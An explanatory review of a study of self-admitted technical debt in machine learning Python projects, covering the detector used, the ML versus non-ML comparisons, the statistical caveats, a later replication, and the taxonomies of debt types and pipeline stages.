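# Self-admitted technical debt in machine learning software: the study by Bhatia, Khomh, Adams and Hassan

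## What is self-admitted technical debt, and how did the study look for it?

Technical debt is the future work created by choosing a quick solution over a sounder one in software. A team that skips a proper design to meet a deadline ships sooner, but later changes are slower and riskier. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared this to borrowing money: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt" (quoted in Allman, 2012, *Managing Technical Debt*). In this metaphor, a little borrowing does no harm if the team repays it soon by rewriting the code. Until then, every change takes extra work, which is the interest on the debt.

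Debt of this kind is hard for other developers to see. *Identifying self-admitted technical debt in open source projects using text mining* (Huang, Shihab and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a programmer, Bob, who knows he hardcoded a parameter before a deadline, while whoever inherits his code does not. Sometimes, though, the programmer leaves a note. In 2014, Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab introduced the term self-admitted technical debt (SATD) for technical debt that a developer acknowledges in writing, typically in a source code comment. They read 101,762 comments from four open-source projects, including the Eclipse programming environment and the Apache web server, and found admissions in 2.7% to 31% of files. They also identified 62 words and phrases that indicate SATD, including "hack", "kludge" and "this isn't quite right".

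Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, looked for such notes in machine learning (ML) code. Their opening example comes from Mead-ML, a natural language processing application, where one piece of code saves a dummy matrix of zeros. In two comments beside it, the developers admit that this is a stopgap until they build checkpointing (saving a model's state during training so that work can resume from there). The program runs, and without the comments a newcomer might well think the zeros were intentional.

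Researchers disagree about what the concept covers. Philippe Kruchten and colleagues exclude missing features and known bugs, while Gabriele Bavota and Barbara Russo, who in 2016 sorted the admissions in 159 traditional projects into types, include both. Bhatia and colleagues follow Bavota and Russo, so they count a "TODO" for an unbuilt feature as debt.

### Why machine learning looked like a worse case

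The suspicion that ML code accumulates more debt than other code comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues. Ordinary software has fixed boundaries between its parts, so a programmer can change one without touching the others. Strict boundaries are hard to enforce in an ML system because its behaviour comes from data, and a change in the data can alter results in parts of the system that nobody edited.

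Experimentation also adds technical debt. Developers try many variants of a model and keep one, but often leave the code for the others behind as dead branches. Each branch raises the code's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through it, and an obsolete path may run unexpectedly. Configuration is another source of debt. Developers have to choose among algorithms, learning settings and ways of cleaning the data, and keep track of their choices. Bhatia and colleagues point out that a shortcut here produces a less accurate model, which is harder to notice than a crash.

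Sculley and colleagues had no count of admitted debt to support their argument. A later team studied admitted debt in seven deep learning frameworks, which are libraries that other people build on. In 2022, David O'Brien and colleagues sorted admissions in ML software into 23 types, but did not trace when each admission appeared and disappeared. Bhatia and colleagues wanted to test Sculley's argument quantitatively, on applications and against a comparison group.

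Three of the study's four authors, Aaditya Bhatia, Bram Adams and Ahmed Hassan, work at Queen's University in Kingston, Canada, and the fourth, Foutse Khomh, works at Polytechnique Montréal. Khomh had earlier co-authored Fiorella Zampetti's 2017 paper on recommending when developers should admit design debt, and a 2020 study of ten "code smells" (signs of poor design) in deep learning code. Bhatia and colleagues posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 20 November 2023 and revised it on 9 June 2024 and 27 November 2025. *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* published it with a 2025 date.

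The data are much older than that date suggests. Bhatia and colleagues took their last snapshot of the projects in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026), which reran the method on newer repositories, describes the original dataset as covering 2015 to 2021 and predating the use of large language models (LLMs) as software components.

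### Choosing the projects

The authors searched the code-hosting site GitHub with phrases for five domains: self-driving cars, audio processing, autonomous gameplay, image processing and natural language processing. Typical queries were "speech machine learning" and "chatbot machine learning". One more query, plain "machine learning", supplied a sixth group called "Other ML", mostly teaching material. For each query they took GitHub's top 50 results by "best match". (The cap can't have been the whole procedure, or else projects moved between groups, because "Other ML" ended up with 53 projects from its one query.)

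A repository then had to meet five conditions. It could not be a fork, meaning a copy of another repository. It needed at least five Python files and more than a month of development history. It had to implement an ML pipeline, and it could not be an ML library.

The pipeline explains the odd-looking minimum of five files. Following Saleema Amershi and colleagues, the authors divide ML work into five stages:

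- data reading, from databases, files or streams;
- data preprocessing, which turns raw data into something a model can use;
- model building, including training and tuning;
- model validation, where developers check that the model is correct and robust;
- model deployment, which puts it to use in an application.

They reasoned that a mature project would keep these stages in separate files. A script could check the first three conditions. Bhatia alone judged the last two, first reading each project's README, then looking for filenames such as "train.py" if that was not enough, and finally checking the code for imports of ML libraries.

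This left 318 ML projects. The rule against libraries excluded only whole repositories, so library code inside other projects still got in. Three of the example comments in the paper's table of debt types link to copies of setuptools, html5lib and distlib, general-purpose Python packages that the project's own authors didn't write. The copies were in "virtual environments", folders where Python stores the packages a project has installed, and someone had uploaded these folders along with the project. It is unknown how many of the counted comments come from such folders.

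For comparison, Bhatia and colleagues collected 318 non-ML Python projects using the queries "python projects", "server" and an empty search box, and applied matching conditions. They chose "server" partly because back-end code involves the sort of architectural compromises that lead to debt, so any bias from that choice should have made the non-ML group look worse. But this was a convenience sample, because they went down GitHub's list until they had 318 qualifying projects.

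| | ML projects | Non-ML projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 318 | 318 |
| Python files | 20,319 | 65,748 |
| Comments | 424,248 | 1,505,458 |
| Files per project (calculated) | 64 | 207 |
| Comments per file (calculated) | 21 | 23 |

The last two rows are simple divisions that do not appear in the paper. They show that the non-ML projects are about three times larger, while programmers in both groups comment at much the same rate per file. The similar rates matter because a group that hardly commented would have little chance to admit technical debt. The ML file count is uncertain, though, because the paper's breakdown by domain adds up to 18,635 files, 1,684 short of the stated total, and the paper does not explain the gap.

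Besides differing in size, the ML projects are younger, with fewer contributors and fewer commits (saved sets of changes). They also have much higher churn (lines added and removed) per commit. So any difference in debt between the two groups could reflect age or pace of work as well as machine learning itself.

### The SATD detector

There were 1.9 million comments, too many to read by hand, so Bhatia and colleagues used the pre-trained text classifier in *SATD Detector* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The tool implements a method that Huang and colleagues had published the year before.

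The program first removes digits and punctuation from a comment, converts it to lower case and cuts each word to its stem, so that "stemmed" becomes "stem". It also removes common words such as "the". Standard lists of such words include "should" and "have", but Huang and colleagues kept these two because a comment that says the code "should have" something is often an admission of technical debt.

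Next comes a choice of which words to pay attention to. For each word $w$ and the label $t$ ("this comment admits debt"), the method computes the information gain

$$IG(w,t)=\sum_{t'\in\{t,\bar t\}}\ \sum_{w'\in\{w,\bar w\}} p(w',t')\,\log\frac{p(w',t')}{p(w')\,p(t')}$$

where the bars mean "absent". If a word turns up equally often in both sorts of comment, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and the word scores nothing. The method keeps the top 10% of words.

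It uses those words to train a separate naive Bayes classifier on each training project. Each classifier multiplies together how typical each word in a comment is of debt comments, does the same for ordinary comments, and picks the more likely label. The classifiers then label each new comment by majority vote. Separate training helps because projects phrase their admissions differently, and the vote stops one project's phrasing from dominating.

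The training comments came from eight Java projects, including the text editor jEdit and the charting library JFreeChart, and Everton Maldonado and Shihab had labelled them by hand. The projects contained 212,413 comments. After duplicates, machine-generated text, commented-out code and most licence notices were removed, the per-project figures add up to 31,870. On average, 9.45% of these admitted debt. Bhatia and colleagues describe no such clean-up of their own comments, so their percentages have a different denominator and aren't comparable with the 9.45%.

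Huang and colleagues tested the method on each of eight projects after training it on the other seven. Average precision, the share of flagged comments that actually admitted debt, was 0.756. Average recall, the share of real admissions that the method found, was 0.733. The F1 score, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged 0.737 and ranged from 0.518 on jEdit to 0.841 on JRuby. Selvanayagam and colleagues cite 0.82 for the same detector, which matches the better projects rather than the average.

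The older method, searching for Potdar and Shihab's 62 phrases, had slightly better precision (0.770) but a recall of only 0.069. It missed more than nine admissions in ten, probably in part because the list includes "fixme" but not "todo". Even a longer list would probably miss the comment "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer", which Bhatia and colleagues use to show what the classifier can do. The developer is saying that the number was a guess, but uses neither "TODO" nor any of the 62 phrases.

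That is an advantage for ML code, where much of the doubt concerns numbers like this one. But the test projects were all traditional Java software. A score of 0.737 there is weak evidence of how well the detector works on Python comments about neural networks, and no evidence that it makes mistakes equally often in the two groups.

### Five questions, and what comments leave out

The authors put five questions to this material:

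1. How much admitted debt do ML projects contain, compared with non-ML projects?
2. What kinds of debt do ML developers admit?
3. Which stages of the ML pipeline hold the most of it?
4. How soon does admitted debt appear, and how long does it last?
5. What distinguishes the admissions that stay for a long time from those that vanish quickly?

Only the first and fourth research questions involve both groups of projects. For the first, the authors ran the detector over the comments in each group. For the fourth, they went through the projects' commit histories and applied survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event. For the second and third, they classified 611 flagged comments from ML projects by hand. This labelling had already taken months, so they did not label an equivalent sample of non-ML comments and instead compared their types with Bavota and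 Russo's published results. For the fifth, they trained a model on measures such as churn and complexity, again for ML code only.

All five answers depend on what programmers chose to write down, so the study misses shortcuts that nobody noticed or that somebody noticed but didn't mention. More admissions could therefore mean either worse code or more candid programmers. Potdar and Shihab found that more experienced developers add more SATD, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

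Developers also admit debt outside code comments. Selvanayagam and colleagues note earlier research that found such admissions in issue trackers, where teams record bugs and planned work. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub issues, Trello and Jira may hold admissions they did not count. If ML teams and other teams split their admissions differently between comments and trackers, comparing comments alone will be misleading.

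Bhatia and colleagues say their study doesn't cover debt in the training data or model files. This is awkward because the question came from the worries of Sculley and colleagues, some of which are about more than code. Dead experimental code and muddled settings are found in source files, where someone may leave a comment about them, but a model's dependence on a badly documented dataset mostly isn't.

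## Does machine learning code contain more admitted debt than other code?

By the detector's count, machine learning code contains admitted debt at about twice the rate of other code. Bhatia and colleagues found that 1.87% of comments in ML projects admit debt, against 0.93% in non-ML projects. These rates imply roughly 7,900 admissions in the ML code and 14,000 in the much larger body of non-ML code (a calculation that isn't in the paper). There are 0.39 admissions per Python file in ML projects and 0.21 in non-ML projects, so the ratio is close to two by either measure.

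The percentages mean little on their own. Bavota and Russo had found admissions in 0.3% of comments in traditional Java projects, and Bhatia and colleagues call this comparable to their own 0.9%. But that is a threefold difference between two measurements of ordinary software, which is larger than the difference between ML and non-ML code. Only figures that come from the same method are worth comparing. (The paper's conclusion also gives the non-ML figure as 2%, which must be a slip.)

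The ML domains differ a good deal:

| Domain | Projects | Python files | Comments admitting debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 39 | 1,701 | 3.2% |
| Autonomous gameplay | 50 | 1,254 | 3.0% |
| Natural language processing | 78 | 3,357 | 2.2% |
| Image processing | 60 | 4,393 | 1.9% |
| Audio processing | 38 | 2,484 | 1.6% |
| Other ML | 53 | 5,446 | 1.6% |

Every domain is above the non-ML figure, even the teaching material in "Other ML", so no single field is responsible for the gap. The two domains with the most admitted debt also have the fewest files. Game projects average 25 files, and a few untidy ones could account for the 3%. Bhatia and colleagues don't explain why the domains rank in this order.

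### The bootstrap

In the abstract, the authors write that ML projects have a "median percentage of SATD" twice that of non-ML projects. This figure doesn't describe the median project, though most readers would assume it does.

The authors pooled all the ML comments, drew 424,248 at random with replacement (so the same comment could be drawn more than once), and calculated the percentage that admitted debt. They did the same for the non-ML comments, with the same number of draws, and repeated the process 1,000 times, a technique called bootstrapping. The median percentage was 1.87% for ML comments and 0.92% for non-ML comments.

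The procedure measures how much the percentage would vary if chance had supplied a slightly different set of comments from the same pool. With so many comments, it hardly varies at all. The expected spread for a share $p$ of $n$ comments is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 0.02 percentage points for the ML group. The authors report somewhat larger standard errors, 0.07 for ML and 0.05 for non-ML. The gap between the groups is 0.94 points, more than 13 times the largest of these numbers, so a significance test on the samples could only have come out one way.

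The "large" effect size they report also depends on the number of comments sampled. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups. Here that spread is the variation between resamples, which shrinks as the samples get bigger. With ten times as many comments and the same percentages, $d$ would be about three times as large.

The variation that matters is between projects, because comments in one project come from the same few people, who have the same habits. If a hypothetical ML project had 40,000 comments and 5% of them admitted debt, it would supply 2,000 of the 7,900 ML admissions. Without it, the ML figure would drop from 1.87% to about 1.5%. Resampling comments can't reveal this, because the big project makes up about the same proportion of every sample. Resampling whole projects would reveal it, and so would the median of the 318 project percentages,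 but Bhatia and colleagues report neither.

### Is churn the reason?

ML developers constantly rewrite their code as they look for a better model, and Bhatia and colleagues suspected that this churn might account for the debt. They tested whether a simpler property of the code could explain the gap between ML and other code: churn, the number of files changed per commit, or complexity. They also divided each measure by lines of code so that long files wouldn't look worse merely for being long.

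To express the differences they used Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the value for a randomly chosen ML file and $Y$ the value for a randomly chosen non-ML file, then

$$\delta = P(X>Y) - P(X<Y)$$

Delta for churn was 0.8, so the ML file has the higher churn in about nine pairs out of ten. Within ML code, files with admitted debt also had more churn for their size than files without it. ML code was less complex, with a delta of 0.2 among files containing debt. The difference in the number of files changed was negligible, with a delta below 0.1.

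The authors conclude that the gap persists "after explicitly controlling for potential confounding factors". But they only compared the two groups on one metric at a time, whereas controlling for these factors usually means comparing ML and non-ML files that have the same churn, or fitting a single model with all the factors in it. Their comparison rules out the number of files changed, which is nearly equal in both groups, and makes complexity an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out churn, which differs enormously between the groups and in the direction that could explain the gap. They also didn't test the age of the projects or the number of contributors, although the groups differ on both.

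In their closing pages, the authors say that churn is the better explanation of their results overall after all. This is compatible with their earlier position if ML work leads to debt through churn, because experiments cause rewriting and rewriting leaves shortcuts behind. Adjusting for churn would then remove the effect they wanted to measure. But a team that rewrote a web application just as fast should then end up with just as much debt, and the blurred boundaries and data dependence that worried Sculley and colleagues would explain little of it. Comparing files with equal churn would help to decide between the two explanations, and the authors have the data to do it.

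Another possible cause is how the teams work. Cynthia, Almarimi and Roy (2025), in *How Do Community Smells Influence Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Projects?*, looked for "community smells", which are signs that a group of developers is badly organised or communicates poorly. Examples include the organisational silo, where subgroups barely talk to each other, and radio silence, where formal procedures hold up every decision. They ran an automatic detector for ten such smells on 155 ML projects, release by release, and found five of the ten in nearly every project.

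They tested the link with admitted debt in only 36 of the 155. In 22 of these, releases with more smells also had more admitted debt, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.73. The link was commoner in bigger communities:

- 8 of 19 projects with fewer than 50 contributors;
- 8 of 10 projects with 50 to 150;
- 6 of 7 projects with more than 150.

Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, far fewer than the 22 found. However, Cynthia and colleagues correlated raw counts, not percentages, and both counts can rise just because a project is growing. They describe the result as co-occurrence, not causation.

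It also can't explain the gap between ML and other code, because it had no non-ML group. It found more smells and more debt in larger communities, but the ML projects in the original study had fewer contributors than the non-ML ones. If anything, that difference would predict less debt in the ML projects.

### How many flagged comments really admit debt?

Bhatia and colleagues read 611 of the flagged ML comments by hand and had to set aside about 40%. Some were false positives, some were a bare "TODO" with no explanation, and some were too obscure to classify. The researchers don't report how many fell into each group, which matters because a bare "TODO" is arguably still an admission. Their later count by pipeline stage suggests that most were false positives, because it covers only 370 of the 611 comments even though it includes those whose stage they couldn't identify. If so, the detector's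 precision on ML code would be about 0.6, compared with 0.756 in the earlier tests on Java projects.

They checked no flagged comments from non-ML projects. Their reply to the obvious objection is that the detector probably makes similar mistakes in both groups, so the ratio should survive. Whether it does depends on what "similar" means. The true share of comments admitting debt is

$$\text{true share}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

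If recall is the same in both groups, only precision matters. The table below shows some possibilities, assuming the whole 40% are errors. The first row comes from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its numbers.

| Assumption about the errors | ML | Non-ML | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flags taken at face value) | 1.87% | 0.93% | 2.0 |
| 40% of flags wrong in both groups | 1.12% | 0.56% | 2.0 |
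| 40% wrong in ML, 24% in non-ML (as in the Java tests) | 1.12% | 0.70% | 1.6 |
| 40% wrong in ML, none in non-ML | 1.12% | 0.93% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary comments misread equally often in both groups | 1.12% | 0.18% | about 6 |

The fourth row is the worst case for the study's finding, and even there ML code has slightly more admitted debt. The case is unrealistic because it assumes perfect detection on ordinary software, which no detector of this kind achieves.

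The last row interprets "similar mistakes" differently. If 0.75% of all ML comments are false alarms, and the detector raises false alarms at the same rate in non-ML code, then most of the non-ML flags are wrong and the real gap is much wider than reported. The third row seems a more sensible guess, but it may overstate how many non-ML flags are correct. Precision tends to fall where admissions are rare, because there are more ordinary comments to misread, and admissions are far rarer here than in the Java tests. So the doubling could be an overestimate or an underestimate, and the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

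The library code bundled into some projects is a separate problem, because its comments may be real admissions of debt that have nothing to do with ML. It supplied 3 of the 14 examples in the paper's table of debt types, though the authors didn't choose those examples at random, so they can't be used to estimate the overall share. Two of the three come from a single teaching project in which different chapters have their own virtual environments, so the project probably contains several copies of the same packages, each of which adds to a pooled count.

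Including installed packages could raise or lower the ratio. General-purpose packages with an ordinary rate of admitted debt would lower the ML figure and hide part of the gap, while packages full of "XXX" notes would raise it. Some non-ML projects may also contain installed packages. Skipping every folder named "venv" or "site-packages" would have removed most of the problem.

### The 2026 replication

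Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the comparison on code they collected up to November 2025. They drew 159 ML projects at random from the original 318 and used the current version of each. For the non-ML group, they searched GitHub again with the original keywords and filters and took 159 projects. They added a third group of 159 LLM repositories, all begun since November 2022, which they found with 41 queries such as "langchain" and "rag". This third group differs somewhat from the others because 101 of its repositories are infrastructure or tools, and the original study had excluded ML libraries.

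| Group | Comments | Flagged as debt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 502,592 | 19,875 | 3.95% |
| ML | 153,602 | 6,293 | 4.10% |
| Non-ML | 120,791 | 3,896 | 3.23% |

ML code again has more admitted debt, but the ratio is 1.27 instead of 2. Cohen's $d$ between ML and non-ML repositories is 0.42, which Selvanayagam and colleagues call moderate, though it is small on the scale they cite. Between LLM and ML repositories, it is a negligible 0.04.

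They suggest that the gap has narrowed because AI development has matured, with standard frameworks replacing improvised code. Their numbers don't fit this explanation well. If better habits had narrowed the gap, the share in ML projects should have fallen, or at least risen less than it did. It more than doubled, from 1.87% to 4.10%, in projects drawn from the same set, while the non-ML share more than tripled. The gap in percentage points barely moved, from 0.94 to 0.87. The ratio shrank because both shares rose by a little over two points, which looks more like a change in measurement than a change in how people write ML software.

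Selvanayagam and colleagues don't explain why the levels are so much higher with what they describe as the same detector, but changes to the software or to how comments were counted may be responsible. They had to update outdated software in the original package, and they list an "extended SATD detector" among their released materials without saying what the extension does. They describe the LLM total as "unique" comments, so they may have removed duplicates, which the original authors don't mention doing. If they did this for all three groups, they would have removed repeated licence notices and bundled packages from the denominator.

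The non-ML projects are also much smaller than those in the original study, with about 760 comments each instead of 4,700. They are therefore closer in size to the ML projects, which have about 970, and this may partly explain why the ratio fell.

AI coding tools complicate any comparison with newer code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared changes submitted by five coding agents with human changes on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex added fewer "TODO" markers and over-long lines, measured together, than people did. In the median change from Copilot, Claude Code or Cursor, 4% to 8% of the added lines were comments, while the median human change had none.

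A project that adopts one of these three tools therefore gains ordinary comments, and its percentage of admitted debt can fall even if nobody has fixed anything. This effect lowers the percentages, so it can't explain why they are higher in the replication. But it could make the LLM repositories, the newest of the three groups, look cleaner than they are.

False positives are an even bigger problem for a ratio of 1.27 than for a ratio of 2. Selvanayagam and colleagues hand-checked 377 flagged comments from LLM repositories and found that 166 of them (44%) didn't admit debt. They report no such check for their ML or non-ML groups. If the error rates in the third row of the table above applied to their data, the ML and non-ML shares would be nearly equal, at about 2.4% or 2.5%. In the worst case, with 40% of the ML flags wrong and none of the non-ML ones, ML code would have less admitted debt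 than other code. Hand-labelling a few hundred flagged comments from non-ML projects would narrow the range considerably, but neither team did it.

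## What kinds of debt do developers admit, and in which parts of the code?

Bhatia and colleagues read a random sample of 611 flagged comments by hand, balanced across the application domains. To sort them, they started from Bavota and Russo's types: requirement, code, design, defect, test and documentation debt. Other researchers had since added refactoring as a kind of code debt, and "on-hold" debt, where code waits for something to change elsewhere. When a comment fitted none of these, Bhatia and colleagues created a new type.

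Two of the authors discussed 50 practice comments together and then labelled 65 from the sample separately. Their agreement was 94%, measured as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of comments they agreed on, and $p_e$ is the share that two people using the same mix of labels would agree on by chance. The agreement is very high, but it covers only a tenth of the sample. Bhatia labelled the other 546 comments alone. The authors then removed false positives and comments too vague to classify, which left 367.

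| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 36% | "TODO handle attention histories" |
| Code | 30% | "TODO make this code simpler" |
| Configuration | 12% | "TODO Also add batch_size and other extraction specific configs to file" |
| Known defect | 8% | "TODO unintended side effect on e.g. 2003 05 09" |
| Design | 6% | "XXX should this method be made more general" |
| Inadequate testing | 5% | "TODO 1 Test the fully_connected and conv2d function" |

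In the paper's table of debt types, the examples of defect and design debt come from general-purpose libraries bundled with ML projects, not from ML code.

Requirement debt consists mostly of improvements to existing features (20%) and features that nobody has built yet (15%). The "attention histories" comment marks an unwritten part of a model in the Neural Monkey project, and it reads more like a to-do item than an admitted shortcut. Under Kruchten's narrower definition, which excludes missing features and known bugs, 44% of the admissions in this table wouldn't count as technical debt.

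Code debt splits almost evenly into poor internal quality, code that needs simplifying, and workarounds. One developer describes some text-processing code as "naive and probably not robust".

### Is the mix different in ML software?

*23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2022), an earlier study that sorted ML admissions into 23 types, is a useful check. O'Brien, Biswas and colleagues labelled 856 comments from 2,641 popular Python repositories, including ML applications and ML tools. At least two people checked every label. The team also excluded comments in folders of installed packages, about a fifth of the candidates at that point.

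Researchers in another study tested the same detector on 1,255 ML comments. It found only 54% of the 35 real admissions, so they added a keyword search. Bhatia and colleagues didn't add one, so their percentages describe only the admissions the detector caught.

| Type | Bavota and Russo (Java) | Bhatia and colleagues (ML, Python) | O'Brien and colleagues (ML, Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 20% | 36% | 41% |
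| Code | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| Defect | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Design | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Testing | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| Documentation | 10% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Configuration | no such type | 12% | no such type in this scheme |

Both ML studies found much more requirement debt than Bavota and Russo did, and about half as much defect debt. With samples of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 16 points or more. Documentation debt almost disappears. (In their text, Bhatia and colleagues put it at 6% and call that similar to traditional software. Their table gives 0.6%, and the other team's 2% suggests that the table is right.)

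Machine learning may not be the cause, though. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Bavota and Russo studied Java projects, and that Java and Python programmers may manage debt differently. Separating the effect of the language from the effect of ML would require a labelled sample of non-ML Python comments, which neither team produced.

### Configuration debt and inadequate testing

Bhatia and colleagues added two types to the older scheme. One, configuration debt, has 42 comments and covers doubtful or badly documented hyperparameters (settings a developer chooses before training), model options and data pipeline choices. In the table's example, the developer hasn't yet recorded the batch size, the number of items processed at a time, in a file where others could find it. In other comments, one developer notes a "hardcoded search strategy" and another plans to use "better initializers"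 (better starting values for the model's weights).

Inadequate testing, with 17 comments, covers tests that developers have put off writing. Bhatia and colleagues take the older scheme's test debt type to mean poor-quality tests rather than missing ones.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that these two types "were not found in traditional software projects", but that is true only in the sense that Bavota and Russo had no labels with these names. They would have put a Java comment about a doubtful timeout setting under another heading, perhaps as a feature to improve. The conclusion does have some support, because Bavota and Russo built their types from the comments they read and would probably have added a label for settings if many comments had mentioned them. But the definition of configuration debt that Bhatia and colleagues use covers only settings that govern ML systems, so it excludes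 ordinary software however messy its settings are.

Bhatia and colleagues seem to have expected such debt in ordinary software, because they chose "server" as a search term partly for the "configuration management challenges" of back-end code.

A small sample of non-ML comments could have settled this point. If 12% of non-ML admissions concerned configuration, the chance of finding none among 50 genuine admissions would be about 1 in 600 (a calculation that isn't in the paper). Because some flagged comments are false positives, finding 50 genuine admissions would mean reading 80 or 90 of them.

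The claim is weaker still for testing. Test debt made up 8% of Bavota and Russo's sample and 5% of this one, and a note to write a missing test is hardly specific to ML. The 17 comments are also little help in estimating how often tests are missing. Bhatia et al. remark that the ML projects they studied lack test cases, so most developers who skipped tests evidently didn't leave a comment about it.

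Sculley and colleagues had already warned of configuration debt, and Bogner and colleagues had listed it as a type of ML debt, as Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues had found Sculley's category too broad to be useful and split it into five: data processing, data storage, weights, layers and hyperparameters. Bhatia and colleagues added a measurement, finding that about one in eight of the admissions they classified concerns a setting. Many of those settings, such as the number of training iterations, have no counterpart in most other software.

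### Where in the pipeline the debt is

The authors also assigned the comments to the five pipeline stages, using the file name, the function name and the logic of the surrounding code. Agreement between two authors on 65 comments was 81%, lower than for the types of debt.

| Location | Comments | Share of comments placed in a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model building | 111 | 39.8% |
| Data preprocessing | 92 | 33.0% |
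| Data reading | 32 | 11.5% |
| Model deployment | 29 | 10.4% |
| Model validation | 15 | 5.4% |
| Non-ML code | 69 | – |
| Unknown | 22 | – |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The paper's own table gives 29.0% for model building because it includes non-ML code and unknown locations in the total. The paper's text gives 46.7%, rounded to 47% in the recommendations. That figure must be a mistake, since 111, the count for model building, isn't 46.7% of any whole number of comments.

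"Data" and "model" here describe where in the code the debt is, not what type of debt it is. For example, a comment in the preprocessing code of a project called DeepMoji calls the code below it an "ugly hack" for coping with badly encoded spaces. This workaround is a form of code debt in a file that handles data. A large share of debt in preprocessing code therefore doesn't mean that a project's data are bad. Simon and colleagues use the terms differently: "data debt" means data that are poor, unrepresentative or out of date, and "model debt" means an unsuitable model architecture.

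Some of the placements look doubtful. The example for model deployment is a note about "a slight bug in the bounding box annotation data". It appears in a script that processes bounding boxes (rectangles that mark objects in images) and sits in a folder called "datasets", so the script should count as preprocessing under the study's filename rule. A few such errors could reorder the three smaller stages but wouldn't bring any of them near the top two.

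The order of the top two is less certain. If model building and preprocessing really had equal shares, about one sample in five would show a gap of 19 comments or more. O'Brien and colleagues put preprocessing first, but they counted modelling and training as separate stages, whereas Bhatia and colleagues treat both as model building. Together, those two stages have 189 labels, against 190 for preprocessing. In both studies, these two parts of the pipeline hold most of the admitted debt, but neither study shows convincingly which holds more.

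Bhatia and colleagues go further and call these stages "more susceptible" to debt. Their counts can't show this. If stage $s$ contains $n_s$ comments and a fraction $d_s$ of them admit debt, its share of all admissions is

$$\text{share}_s=\frac{d_s\,n_s}{\sum_k d_k\,n_k}$$

A stage's susceptibility to debt depends on $d_s$, but the authors measured only its share of the admissions, which also rises with the amount of code. If half of all pipeline comments were in model-building code, a 39.8% share of the admissions would mean that code had fewer admissions per comment than average. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that preprocessing may lead their list because it has the most code. Sorting a random sample of ordinary comments by stage would supply the missing $n_s$.

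Bhatia and colleagues attribute model building's lead in admitted debt to code churn, which they say comes from frequent retraining as the incoming data change. But they didn't measure churn for each stage, and retraining a model on new data doesn't necessarily involve editing code.

### Deep learning and LLM projects

Later studies divided the debt more finely. In *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues examined 443 comments from files that import TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two main libraries for deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks). They set aside debt that any program could have and sorted the rest into 41 types in seven categories: hardware, programming interfaces, data, model, training, inference and pipeline. In an example from the training category, a developer wrote "TODO: define temperature" and left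 the default value for a setting of the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training.

Recupito, De Martino and colleagues (2025) report in *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* that these 41 types are based on 200 comments. More than half of the sample therefore wasn't specific to deep learning, even in files that use a deep learning library. Each type has only about five comments on average, so the list is better evidence that a kind of debt exists than of how common it is.

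Pepe and colleagues kept only comments containing "TODO", "FIXME", "HACK" or "XXX", so their search would have missed the remark about 300 iterations, one of the clearest examples of configuration debt.

Selvanayagam and colleagues classified 143 admissions from LLM repositories and proposed three more types:

- Model dependency debt (11.2%), where code has to wait for an outside library to change, as in "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated".
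- Model-stack workaround debt (6.3%), where developers make up for something that outside models or tools lack, as in "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". (A tokenizer splits text into the units that a model reads.)
- Performance optimization debt (4.9%), where developers put off tuning code for particular hardware.

The sample is small, and the percentages correspond to 16, 9 and 7 comments. The paper gives two figures for requirement debt, 11.9% and 23.1%. Only the higher figure would make it the most common type, as it is in ML projects.

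Selvanayagam and colleagues describe the three types as unique to LLM software, but they didn't classify comments from their other two groups. At least the most common type has earlier examples. O'Brien and colleagues had a type for ML code that is waiting on an external library, and in a comment from Pepe and colleagues' sample, a developer promises to replace a line once PyTorch's TorchScript supports the alternative.

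The choice of projects could also explain much of it. O'Brien and colleagues compared six groups of ML-specific debt in tools and applications, and found that dependence on other code made up 33% of the total in tools and 23% in applications. Most of the LLM repositories are infrastructure or tools, so we would expect many comments about outside libraries even if LLMs themselves made no difference.

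Of the LLM debt, 30% is in deployment and monitoring, 24% in shared code such as logging, 23% in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and 8% in evaluation. Selvanayagam and colleagues infer that running LLMs produces more debt than designing them. But a collection that includes software for serving models to users will contain a lot of deployment code, and these shares are again not adjusted for the amount of code.

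### The advice on settings, tests and teaching

For configuration debt, Bhatia and colleagues recommend keeping settings in separate files under version control, using experiment-tracking tools such as DVC or MLflow. Automatic checks would reject code that introduces hard-coded constants. Each file would have an owner and a review date, on which the system would create a task for the team to recheck the settings.

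The review date may be the most useful part. Moving "300 iterations" into a settings file makes the number easier to find and reproduce, but it is still a guess until someone tries other values. Teams would also need new checks, because existing ones miss most of this debt. Pepe and colleagues ran Prospector, a bundle of Python code checkers, on the files in their sample. Its warnings were even somewhat related to only 21 of 432 admissions, and only four of those 21 were specific to deep learning.

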